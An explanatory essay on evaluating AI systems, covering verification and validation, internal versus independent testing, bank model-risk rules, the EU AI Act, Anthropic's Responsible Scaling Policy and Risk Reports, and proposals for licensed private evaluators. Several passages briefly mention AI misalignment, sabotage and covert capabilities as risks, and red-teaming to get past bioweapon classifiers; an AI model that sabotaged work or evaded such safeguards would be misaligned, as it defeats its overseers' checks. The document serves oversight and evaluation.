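# Internal and external evaluation of AI systems, before release and in operation, and the role of regulators

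## What verification and validation are, and who can carry them out

Evaluating an AI system means using a documented method to find out how well it meets a set of criteria. These may include accuracy, safety, security and usefulness to the buyer. The company that builds a system usually evaluates it. Hospitals and banks evaluate systems they are thinking of buying, and private laboratories, universities and government agencies evaluate systems that belong to others. Evaluation is internal when the developer carries it out or controls it, and external when a private or public body outside the developer carries it out. Companies, researchers and governments disagree about how much of each kind a system needs, when it is needed, and who should make the final decision.

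Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation is checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a sketch of a standard for evaluating AI by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes both definitions from ISO 9000, a general standard for quality management. It adds that someone can verify a system by working from the specification alone, but has to know the user, the use and the setting to validate it. Testing and interviews with users are two ways of doing either.

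### One alert, two checks

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that monitors patients for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. Under its specification, the program reads eight values from each patient's record every fifteen minutes, including heart rate, temperature and white-cell count. It multiplies each value by a fixed weight, adds the results, and messages the ward nurse if the total exceeds 6.

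To verify the alert, an engineer feeds it a few thousand artificial records whose correct scores are already known. Some deliberately include difficult cases, such as a missing temperature, a laboratory value in the wrong units, or a patient who changes wards at midnight. The alert passes if every score is correct and every message reaches the right nurse. The engineer can do all this from an office without meeting a patient.

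Validating the alert requires observing its use on the ward. Suppose the hospital follows 1,000 admissions, and 50 of those patients develop sepsis. The alert fires for 40 of them, but in 30 of those cases it fires after doctors have started antibiotics, because one of the eight values comes from a blood test that doctors order only when they already suspect sepsis. The alert therefore gives useful warning for only 10 of the 50 patients. It also fires for 160 patients who never develop sepsis, so only one alert in twenty identifies a case early. The software fails validation even though it computes every score exactly as specified.

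A product can also fail verification and still work on the ward. The programmers of a rival product leave out the white-cell count by mistake, so it fails verification on the first record. But on the ward it warns nurses about 35 of the 50 patients, hours before any doctor suspects anything. A hospital should still take the failed check seriously, because a product that works for reasons nobody specified may stop working when somebody corrects the mistake.

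Most current AI is harder to check than this alert. A chatbot has no specification like the alert's eight-line formula, and NIST considers formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has some property, generally out of reach for large models. Some goals are hard to turn into testable criteria at all. Evaluators can instead check the developer's own claims. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, distinguishes this from evaluation against criteria that don't depend on those claims. Checking claims leads more easily to a yes-or-no answer, and consumer-protection law already provides remedies when a claim is false. But a developer who claims little can pass easily.

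Validation is difficult in its own way because the necessary knowledge is divided between different parties. NIST points out that a model's developer understands the model but seldom knows what resellers and end users will do with it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the technical insight. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, show that a good result may support only a narrow claim. Their example is a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. In a retrospective study, the system agreed closely with ophthalmologists. This supports the claim that it detects the disease in photographs, but a particular clinic would need further evidence to justify letting it guide referrals.

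The terms have no settled definitions. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the terms that certifiers and inspectors use, distinguishes the two differently: validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible, and verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true. When NIST published a draft of another evaluation framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, in August 2026, it was still asking the public how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Medical statisticians use "validation" for almost any measurement of how well a model predicts. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) calls the term ill defined and warns that readers take "validated" as a seal of approval, even though many models that have gone through a validation still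 perform poorly.

### Two meanings of "external"

The medical usage causes a confusion of its own. For Collins and colleagues, a validation is internal if it uses the data, or the data source, that produced the model, and external if it uses different data. The identity of the tester does not come into it. In debates about AI policy, "external" usually means that someone other than the developer did the testing. A vendor that tries its sepsis alert on records from a foreign hospital has therefore carried out an external validation and an internal evaluation in one go. Tester and data vary separately, which gives four combinations:

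| | Data from the source that produced the model | Data from another place or time |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tests | The vendor tests the alert on records it held back from the original hospital | The vendor tests the alert on records from a hospital abroad |
| An outsider tests | An audit firm reruns the vendor's test on the vendor's records | A university tests the alert on patients in its own hospital |

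There are real cases of all four. Every model starts in the top left-hand corner, and Collins and colleagues show what can go wrong there. They took records of 20,207 trauma patients and fitted models to predict death within 28 days, using four real predictors and ten columns of pure noise. They then scored each model on the same records used to build it, using the c statistic, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a model that gives every patient who died a higher risk than every patient who lived. A model built on all the records scored 0.815. Models built on small samples scored from 0.7 to just under 1, and on average their scores were far too high. Statisticians correct for this by repeatedly building the model on part of the data and testing it on the rest, but the data still come from one source. Researchers who split a dataset at random often call the two parts independent, but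 Collins and colleagues reject that description.

Developers can validate their own models on new data, and research on heart disease has many examples. Cai, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease*, searched the literature up to July 2021 and found 106 external validations, covering 103 AI models. In every case, the investigators who built the model also ran the validation and reported it in the same article, so none of the validations was independent.

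In accounting, outside firms commonly check a company's claims using the company's own evidence. The accountancy firm PwC, in a comment that NTIA cites, proposed the same arrangement for AI, in which a company's management asserts that its system complies with a standard and an outside firm gives assurance on that assertion. If the outside firm looks only at the company's test records, it may catch a miscalculation or a missing result, but for a medical system it will not discover that the patients in the records were unlike the patients the system will be used on.

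The fourth combination is a new tester and new data. ColonFlag, a model that estimates the risk of colorectal cancer from blood tests, has been evaluated this way. *Clinical Prediction Models Incorporating Blood Test Trend for Cancer Detection*, a review of such models, reports that Birks and colleagues tested it on British patients and obtained a c statistic of 0.844 three to six months before diagnosis and 0.751 two to three years before. ColonFlag's developers also ran a British test and obtained 0.81 for the shorter interval. Their dataset lacked one of the blood measurements, so they removed that measurement from the model, and the reviewers therefore count this validation as incomplete.

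Medical journals partly address this problem with TRIPOD, a reporting guideline that distinguishes testing a model on new data within the original study (type 3) from testing it in a separate study (type 4). *Clinical predictive models for recurrence and survival*, a review of throat cancer models, found that six models had been tested in a separate study and three only on new data within the original study. A separate study can still have the same authors as the original, so readers have to compare the author lists.

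### The parties, and whose side they are on

Six kinds of organisation can be involved in a single sepsis alert. The company that writes it is the developer, and the hospital that switches it on is the deployer. A private evaluator is a laboratory, audit firm or research group that belongs to neither. An accreditation body examines the evaluators and attests that they are competent. Its authority may come from government, contracts or just the market's acceptance. A regulator applies the law to the alert and to the companies involved. A legislator writes that law, and so decides which evaluations are compulsory and what the regulator may demand. Some proposals add a hybrid called the independent verification organisation, which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems or their developers.

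Legislators have mostly left others to decide what an evaluation should contain. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, observe that the EU's AI Act requires providers of certain general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but gives little guidance on the content of those evaluations. At present, the developer often decides it.

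Certifiers sort these organisations by their interest in the result. Under the ISO/IEC scheme, a first-party assessment is done by the organisation that provides the product. A second-party assessment is done by an organisation with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer. A third-party assessment is done by an organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. NIST's glossary defines *third party testing* by two similar conditions, that the tester had no part in designing the object and will not be its eventual user.

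An outside consultant who audits the sepsis vendor on the vendor's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. ISO/IEC list regulators that protect consumers among their examples of second parties, because these regulators represent the people who use the product. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* instead places government outside the three categories because of its role in regulatory requirements. The NIST version seems more useful for AI, because a regulator may be able to keep the alert out of every hospital in the country, while a hospital can only decline to buy it.

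### Three kinds of independence

ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority. The definition does not specify how much control a customer gains by paying. Software engineers have more precise terms for independence, which they developed while working on weapons and spacecraft. Their main standard is IEEE 1012, and the engineers' association IEEE published the current edition in August 2025. According to IEEE's (2025) summary of the scope, evaluators determine whether the products of each development activity meet that activity's requirements, and whether the finished product satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is the same work done by people with some independence from the developers. That independence has technical, managerial and financial components.

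The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter by a committee that examined the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s, describes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means that the evaluators did not help build the system, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools. If they have to share the developer's tools, they should test those too, in case a shared tool hides an error. Managerial independence means that the evaluators belong to a separate organisation and decide for themselves what to examine, by which methods, in what order, and which problems to pursue. Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the evaluators' budget, so that the developer cannot block an unwelcome inquiry by withholding money.

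An evaluator can have one kind of independence without another. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Shuttle programme because it reported to the centre's director, but it was not financially independent, because part of its money for this work came from the programme. Virginia Tech's *Independent Verification & Validation (IV&V)*, a rule for the university's own computing projects, requires the riskiest projects to have an outside evaluator, paid from the development organisation's project budget.

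The committee described four common arrangements, which run from complete independence to almost none. In classical IV&V all three properties are present: for the Trident submarine, one naval laboratory wrote software and a separate one checked it. In the modified form, different companies write and check the software, but both take direction and money from the same office of the lead contractor. Internal IV&V puts the checkers inside the developer's company under a different manager. In embedded IV&V they sit with the development team and answer to the same boss, and whatever independence they have comes from their own integrity. (An "embedded evaluator" at an AI company today is something else, an outsider who works inside the company with access to its internal systems.)

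Classical IV&V is usually second-party rather than third-party assessment in the certifiers' scheme, because the checkers are usually a contractor hired by the customer or the customer's own staff. NASA's current rule, *SWE-141*, requires IV&V with all three kinds of independence for human spaceflight and for projects that cost more than $1 billion, and a NASA facility usually provides it. So a buyer can run a thoroughly independent evaluation of a developer, and a hospital group with enough money could evaluate the vendor of a sepsis tool this way.

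The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that independent verification and validation (IV&V) teams found errors that would otherwise have been missed, and that their presence alone made developers more careful. The Air Force also found that the further a team was from the daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the people who could act on them.

### When evaluation can happen

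An evaluator can start work before there is a system to run. NASA wants the IV&V team to start no later than the system requirements review, because mistakes cost less to fix before the system is built. During development, the sepsis vendor can verify a good deal using its code and old patient records. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft specification for verifying and validating AI systems, allows for mathematical proof methods from early on and for simulation once a prototype exists.

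A developer may then use the system internally before releasing it. The sepsis vendor skips this stage because it has no patients, but a company that builds general-purpose models goes through it, since its staff can use a new model for their own programming and research. If the model can run commands on the company's computers, it can do damage there before release, and a check done only at release comes too late to prevent that.

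A system is released when its developer makes it available to others. Installation is a separate step, and easy to overlook. In this step, a hospital connects the alert to its own records and laboratory, and its night shift starts using it. This is the hospital's first chance to find out whether the alert works for its patients and with its nurses.

After the alert goes into operation, the hospital opens a cancer ward, the laboratory changes its equipment, and the vendor sends an update. NIST describes evaluation results as time-bound because of changes like these. This applies more to AI than to other products, since some AI systems also keep learning after release. Repeating the validation during operation is called re-validation. In the ISO/IEC draft, a system that does poorly in re-validation goes back to design and development.

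### Five questions about any arrangement

Two laboratories can both be third parties and do very different work. The sepsis vendor hires one of them, sends it a file of scores with no patient records attached, and keeps the right to approve the report. A regulator sends the other into the hospital on public money, with access to the records and the model, permission to publish, and a rule that the alert goes off if it misses too many patients. "External" describes both. To tell them apart, or to compare any other two arrangements, one has to ask:

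- Who tests? A laboratory's name does not settle this if the developer chose the methods and the test cases.
- What may the testers see? With scores alone they can count missed patients. To learn that the alert waits for a blood test doctors order late, they need the model's inputs and the times in the records.
- Who pays, and can the payer cut the budget halfway through?
- Who may publish? A hospital cannot use a finding that the vendor keeps in a drawer.
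- Who can stop the system? El Filali and Bedar describe evaluation results as grounds for deploying a system, widening its use or rolling it back. That works only if the testers, or someone who has to read their report, have the authority to switch it off.

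## The case for evaluation by the developer

When a company tests its own system, its staff run the tests and can see everything about it. The company pays them, chooses what to publish, and can call off the release. Critics of internal evaluation distrust this concentration of control, but it also lets a developer find some faults that outsiders would miss and start repairing them the same day.

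### What only the developer can do

Knowing how a system was designed helps most when a test result is unexpected. An outside laboratory can report that a sepsis alert fires late, but the engineer who chose its inputs will immediately suspect that it is waiting for a blood test result. The Federal Reserve, in *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), accepted that developers and users may do some validation work best, provided that an independent party critically reviews that work and adds its own checks.

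Developers also hold data that outsiders usually lack. Copies of many published test questions are on the open web, and a language model trained on them may have memorized the answers. The developer can search its training data for the questions, while an outsider usually has to guess. Usage records are just as hard for outsiders to get. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported a gap that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had itself disclosed in August 2026. Someone without the company's logs probably could not have counted those chats.

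The developer can also test a large model at intervals during the weeks or months of training, and again after every later adjustment. It can test models that it never sells, too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, covers a system called Model 2, which the company had not released and which an evaluator testing only models on the market would have missed.

A developer can act on its own findings by retraining the model or building a new safeguard, whereas an outside evaluator usually writes a report that somebody else has to act on. When it announced a new version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) credited the earlier versions with pushing it to develop classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers for content that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

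A developer may also have to pay when its product hurts someone. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person can claim compensation from the maker of defective software without proving negligence. This gives the vendor of a sepsis alert a good reason to test it. Liability is a weaker reason to test when victims cannot trace the harm to a product, or when the damage would exceed the company's assets. Frontier developers' safety frameworks deal mostly with harms on that scale, so the liability argument for internal evaluation is weakest for the harms those frameworks mainly cover.

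### One internal evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research organisation GovAI). The August 2026 Risk Report followed Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the two documents give a fairly full picture of how a frontier developer evaluates itself. The vendor of a simpler product would go through the same steps.

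Evaluators need requirements before they can test anything. A general-purpose model has no full specification, so Anthropic lists four things that would make one dangerous: helping people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons; standing in for the rare experts a team would need to invent new weapons of these kinds; committing sabotage when an organisation relies on it heavily; and automating the work of large research teams, especially in AI.

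The next step is a test plan, which specifies the tasks, the version of the system and who will run the tests. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked banks to try extreme inputs and unusual market conditions, and warned that a single test is rarely enough. Anthropic organises its evidence as an argument. The August report's argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a reader who rejects one can see how much of the conclusion depends on it.

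The developer also has to hold some data back until the system is finished. A bank can build a model on loans from 2015 to 2022 and compare the model's forecasts with what borrowers did in 2023, a check that bank regulators call back-testing. This is harder for a frontier developer, which has to keep test questions out of training data that it gathers from much of the internet, and write new questions once its models can answer nearly all the old ones. By August 2026 Anthropic's models could answer nearly all the questions in its best tests of research ability, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is.

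Anthropic's staff do adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which they try to make the system fail. The company also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways round its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of developing an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that would be as effective as all those outsiders combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached the goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with bounties from April to September. This suggests that insiders can match a large group of outsiders at a well-defined task. But Anthropic set the goal, built the system and judged the result, and it would have had nothing to compare the system with if outsiders hadn't taken part in the bounty.

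The developer should also write down, before any results come in, which results would stop the release. A vendor that had required early warning in 30 of the 50 sepsis cases would find it hard to decide afterwards that 10 was enough. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. If a normal year brought three times as much computing power and made training three times as efficient, the combined effect would be like having 9 times the computing power. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' progress, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

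Anthropic sets these thresholds in advance, but it stopped prespecifying the tests in October 2024 because tests go out of date and can miss new risks. Its staff now argue from whatever evidence seems best. That is sensible when tests go out of date so quickly, though it leaves a lot to the judgement of people whose employer wants to release the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. The nonprofit evaluator METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

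The company's experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for flaws in it. Then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They have options between releasing a model and withholding it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes one model that the company released in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners.

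The last step is to leave a record that others can check. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, discloses where it has removed text, and gives the full version to at least 200 employees. These records include admissions that are unfavourable to the company. In an April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its own processes and wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models. In August it raised a risk rating above "very low" because of uncertainty, though it said its arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

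### Builders and validators under one roof

A chief executive is responsible for a company's revenue, so it is awkward for the same person to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. American banks have long separated such roles more strictly. They use models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to keep in reserve. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on how to control those models (usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7).

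Its central idea is "effective challenge", in which informed and objective people criticise a model and can get it changed. The regulators wrote that this takes incentives, competence and influence. Suppose a bank's mortgage department builds a model that predicts which borrowers will default. The department earns more when it lends more, so it may be slow to question a model that approves nearly everyone. So the bank gives the model to validators in another department, whose bonuses do not depend on lending. They know enough statistics to rebuild the model, and they have the authority to block its use until the mortgage department fixes the problems they find.

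The regulators did not want banks to leave the evaluation of a model to its users, because users tend to object when a model costs them money and keep quiet when it makes their results look better. The 2011 guidance also called for a review of every model at least once a year.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps effective challenge and still asks for validators with enough independence and standing, but it drops the annual review and treats the rigour of a validation as more important than where the validators sit in the organisation. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. These are the best-known American rules for internal validation,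 but for now they exclude generative AI and AI agents, the kind of AI that most people have in mind, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a future request for information on how banks use them.

The 2011 idea is still useful for judging a frontier developer. Anthropic has plenty of competence, but influence is more doubtful because the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision with the chief executive. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board's members, normally hear of the decision afterwards. They have to approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from its competitors' models. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and an outside firm checks about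 once a year whether the company followed its procedures. The policy does not set up a separate validation department like a bank's.

In August 2026 Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft Risk Report misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. No human validator could search that much material so quickly. However, Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment, a conflict of interest stated in the review's opening lines.

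### What the law asks of a company that assesses itself

Governments rely on self-assessment too. Under the EU's AI Act, a program for screening job applications is a high-risk system (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). Before selling such a program, a company has to show that it meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The EU has postponed the date from which these rules apply, but the Act already sets out two procedures for showing compliance, in Annexes VI and VII.

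Under Annex VI, the internal control procedure, the provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act and examines its technical documentation to see whether the product meets the requirements. It also confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, registers the system where the Act requires it, and keeps the documentation for ten years. No outsider has to read the documentation before the product goes on sale. A provider that breaches its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

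Under Annex VII, the provider has to convince a notified body of the same things. This certifier audits the quality system, reads the documentation and gets access to the training and testing data. It can demand further tests or run them itself. If every other reasonable way of checking has failed, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. It can refuse a certificate, and it carries out periodic audits. On either route, a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

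Providers assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, including those for hiring, education and credit scoring. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do so only if they have fully applied the official European standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Nannini and colleagues found that by January 2026 only the standard on quality management had completed its public enquiry, and the other main ones were working drafts. AI inside a product with its own safety law, such as a medical device, goes through that law's procedure, so a notified body would probably examine the sepsis alert. The legislators explained in the Act's recitals that they were limiting outside assessment, at least for an initial phase, because certifiers had experience mainly with product safety, where the risks are different. The EU's preference for self-assessment is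 therefore partly due to a shortage of qualified outside assessors.

Cars in the United States are an older example. Since the 1960s, federal law has required manufacturers to certify that each vehicle meets the safety standards, and no agency approves a model before it goes on sale. A manufacturer may not issue the certificate if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys and tests a sample of vehicles, and can order a recall at the manufacturer's expense.

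Self-certification works tolerably well for cars because the manufacturer does not write the standard. The federal brake standard for light vehicles requires them to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres, and anybody with a test track can repeat the test on a car from a dealer. The AI Act also sets requirements for providers, but some are vague, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which two honest engineers may interpret differently. Until the detailed standards arrive, a hiring-software company that certifies itself has to decide much of what its assessment requires.

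Frontier developers have more freedom still, because they write both the standard and the test. California has tried to give such private rules some legal force through SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. A company may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Each of these rules gives a cautious company a reason to promise less in its framework.

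### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, examined twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 to find out how much they promise. They drew up 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They adapted the criteria from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, following a scheme that one of the team had helped to write. They scored every company on every criterion and gave quotations and reasons for each score.

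Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Most of the frameworks also left room for discretion over decisive steps, such as saying that a company "may consider" pausing development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%.

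A company that adopted the best practice already found among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%. That figure is more damaging than low marks against the standards of nuclear power, which may just mean that the field is young. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best practice scored 75%. Appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no advance in the science of evaluation, so scientific uncertainty cannot explain why most companies had not promised to do it.

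The scores measure the companies' written commitments. The team did not try to measure how well the companies carried them out, and a company may test more or less carefully than it promises. The team also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks over time without a clear explanation. Two months later, the company with the highest score rewrote its framework.

### Who can change the rules

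The main objection to self-imposed rules is that a company can change them when they become burdensome. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at acceptable levels. On 24 February 2026, in version 3.0, Anthropic removed that commitment but kept the safeguards already in place. It divided its old promises into plans it would carry out regardless of what its competitors did and recommendations for the whole industry that it would not commit to following alone. Protecting its models against theft by the most capable states became one of the recommendations.

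One reason Anthropic gave publicly was that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Another was that the thresholds had proved hard to apply. Anthropic wrote that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but that passing those tests did not show the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to build some of the stronger safeguards. Williams and Freund report a further reason, that the old rules rewarded Anthropic for failing to notice that it had crossed a threshold, since noticing would have meant expensive safeguards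 or a pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had still relied on those commitments. He credited the company with admitting the change in advance, but argued that it had broken promises and made it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another later.

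Williams and Freund at first sided with the critics but ended up mildly in favour. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and a footnote to the old policy already let it relax its safeguards if a competitor pulled ahead without equivalent ones. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit this than to retain a promise it would not honour. They still saw a loss, because breaking a public promise to pause would have caused an outcry, and a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic believed its own warnings. If Anthropic instead reports that the risk is unacceptable and then justifies the release anyway, the effect will be smaller. The company is also still, in their words, "grading its own homework".

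Anthropic's reasons may well be good, but the objection holds even so, because an outsider who had planned around the old commitment still lost it. In a smaller example, the company found in 2024 that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. The extension may have led to better tests, as Anthropic (2026) argues in its log of the policy's versions, but the company could not have moved a regulator's deadline so easily.

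Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research twice since February. In July 2026 it specified that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress stays level, even if that progress would be much slower without AI. The change took effect on 8 July, a week before the date of the August Risk Report's assessment of the company's models against that threshold. Anthropic explained that the threshold had proved difficult to define and was meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. That may be the full explanation, but an outsider cannot tell whether the company changed the threshold to correct it or because the change was convenient.

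Other revisions have tightened the policy. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to order an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The company has also promised to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. All these promises can be changed through the same procedure, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust. But Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably to have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough.

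## The case for independent private evaluators

Anthropic wants third parties to judge developers' safety arguments. These third parties could work for a government, but several American proposals would instead give the job to private companies and nonprofits. In most of these proposals, the government would license them as independent verification organisations (IVOs) and could revoke their licences. Developers would usually hire the IVOs, much as companies hire accountants to audit their books.

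Fathom, a nonprofit that accepts no donations from corporations, developed this model and campaigns for it. California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *SB 813* (2026), lists Fathom as the source of the state's bill on verification organisations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, another nonprofit, promotes outside audits of frontier developers. In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

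### What a market could do better

Nobody has settled on the best way to test a frontier model, and a legislature that writes one method into law can change it only by voting again. Fathom (2026) argues that competing evaluators could keep improving their methods while the government holds all of them to one public standard. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows this plan. The bill requires an applicant for a licence to submit its benchmarks and methods and explain how it will keep them up to date. The Department of Commerce must revoke the licence if the methods become obsolete.

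Private evaluators can also specialise. An expert in testing a model's hacking ability may know nothing about teaching fractions, and a single agency would have to hire people for both. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes licensing each evaluator only for particular kinds of work. Several evaluators could share a job that none of them could do alone, as long as one took responsibility for the result.

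Private evaluators can also pay more than government agencies, which are limited by official salary scales. This matters because people who can test frontier models can usually get jobs building them. Kalkar and colleagues mention salary caps as one reason to consider keeping even the body that oversees the evaluators outside government.

Private evaluators may also be quicker. Leading laboratories release a new model about every two months, so a laboratory could release three models in the 180 days that the FRONTIER Act gives the Department of Commerce to write its first rules. A licensed evaluator would have seven days to report after deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. But a government laboratory could also test a model without waiting for new rules, so speed is mainly an advantage over regulation by fixed rules.

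The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds an argument from reputation. Accounting firms risk their reputations when they approve a company's books, and Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. The collapse no doubt frightened other auditors, but it came too late for Enron's investors. An AI evaluator's collapse would likewise come too late if carelessness about biological weapons had already caused harm.

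### A private evaluation from start to finish

Kalkar and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluation organisations, describe how a single evaluation should run. One of their examples is a tutoring program built on a frontier model. Suppose a company sells one to schools to teach maths to twelve-year-olds.

Somebody first has to decide whether the tutor needs an outside evaluation. Lawmakers would set the criteria, such as how severe and reversible the harm could be and how vulnerable the affected people are. The decision depends on the use as well as the model. A company may need an outside evaluation if it uses a model to screen job applicants, but not if it uses the same model to draft emails.

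The evaluator then defines what the evaluation covers. For the tutor, this might be version 4.1 with its calculator and content filter, used for homework by pupils aged eleven to thirteen, with a teacher who sets every grade. The evaluator also has to disclose what it will not test, such as how the tutor works for pupils with dyslexia, and explain how each omission limits its conclusions.

Before testing starts, the evaluator records a plan with the question, the methods, the people affected and the evidence it would need to reach a conclusion. It can change the plan later if it documents the change and the reason. Its report must separate the tests it planned from those it added later. Otherwise, an evaluator who ran forty tests could report only the three with striking results. Anthropic stopped specifying its own tests in advance because they went out of date, and a plan that allows documented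 changes would partly solve that problem.

The evaluator then needs evidence from both the model's developer and the schools. If a company refuses a request, it should propose an alternative, and an arbitrator chooses between the request and the alternative. If the developer still withholds its records on how the model handles conversations about self-harm, the evaluator can report that it had too little evidence to judge, so the developer cannot pass by withholding evidence.

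In its findings, the evaluator connects each conclusion to its evidence and explains any conflicting results. If it finds that the tutor accepts wrong answers about fractions in 12% of test conversations in Spanish, it describes the fault and specifies what evidence would show that the company has fixed it.

The company can correct the fault, or dispute the finding and have a second group of evaluators review it. If the company rewrites the tutor's instructions, the evaluator repeats the Spanish tests and checks whether the change has caused other problems, such as the tutor giving away the answers. Any unresolved disagreement remains visible in the record.

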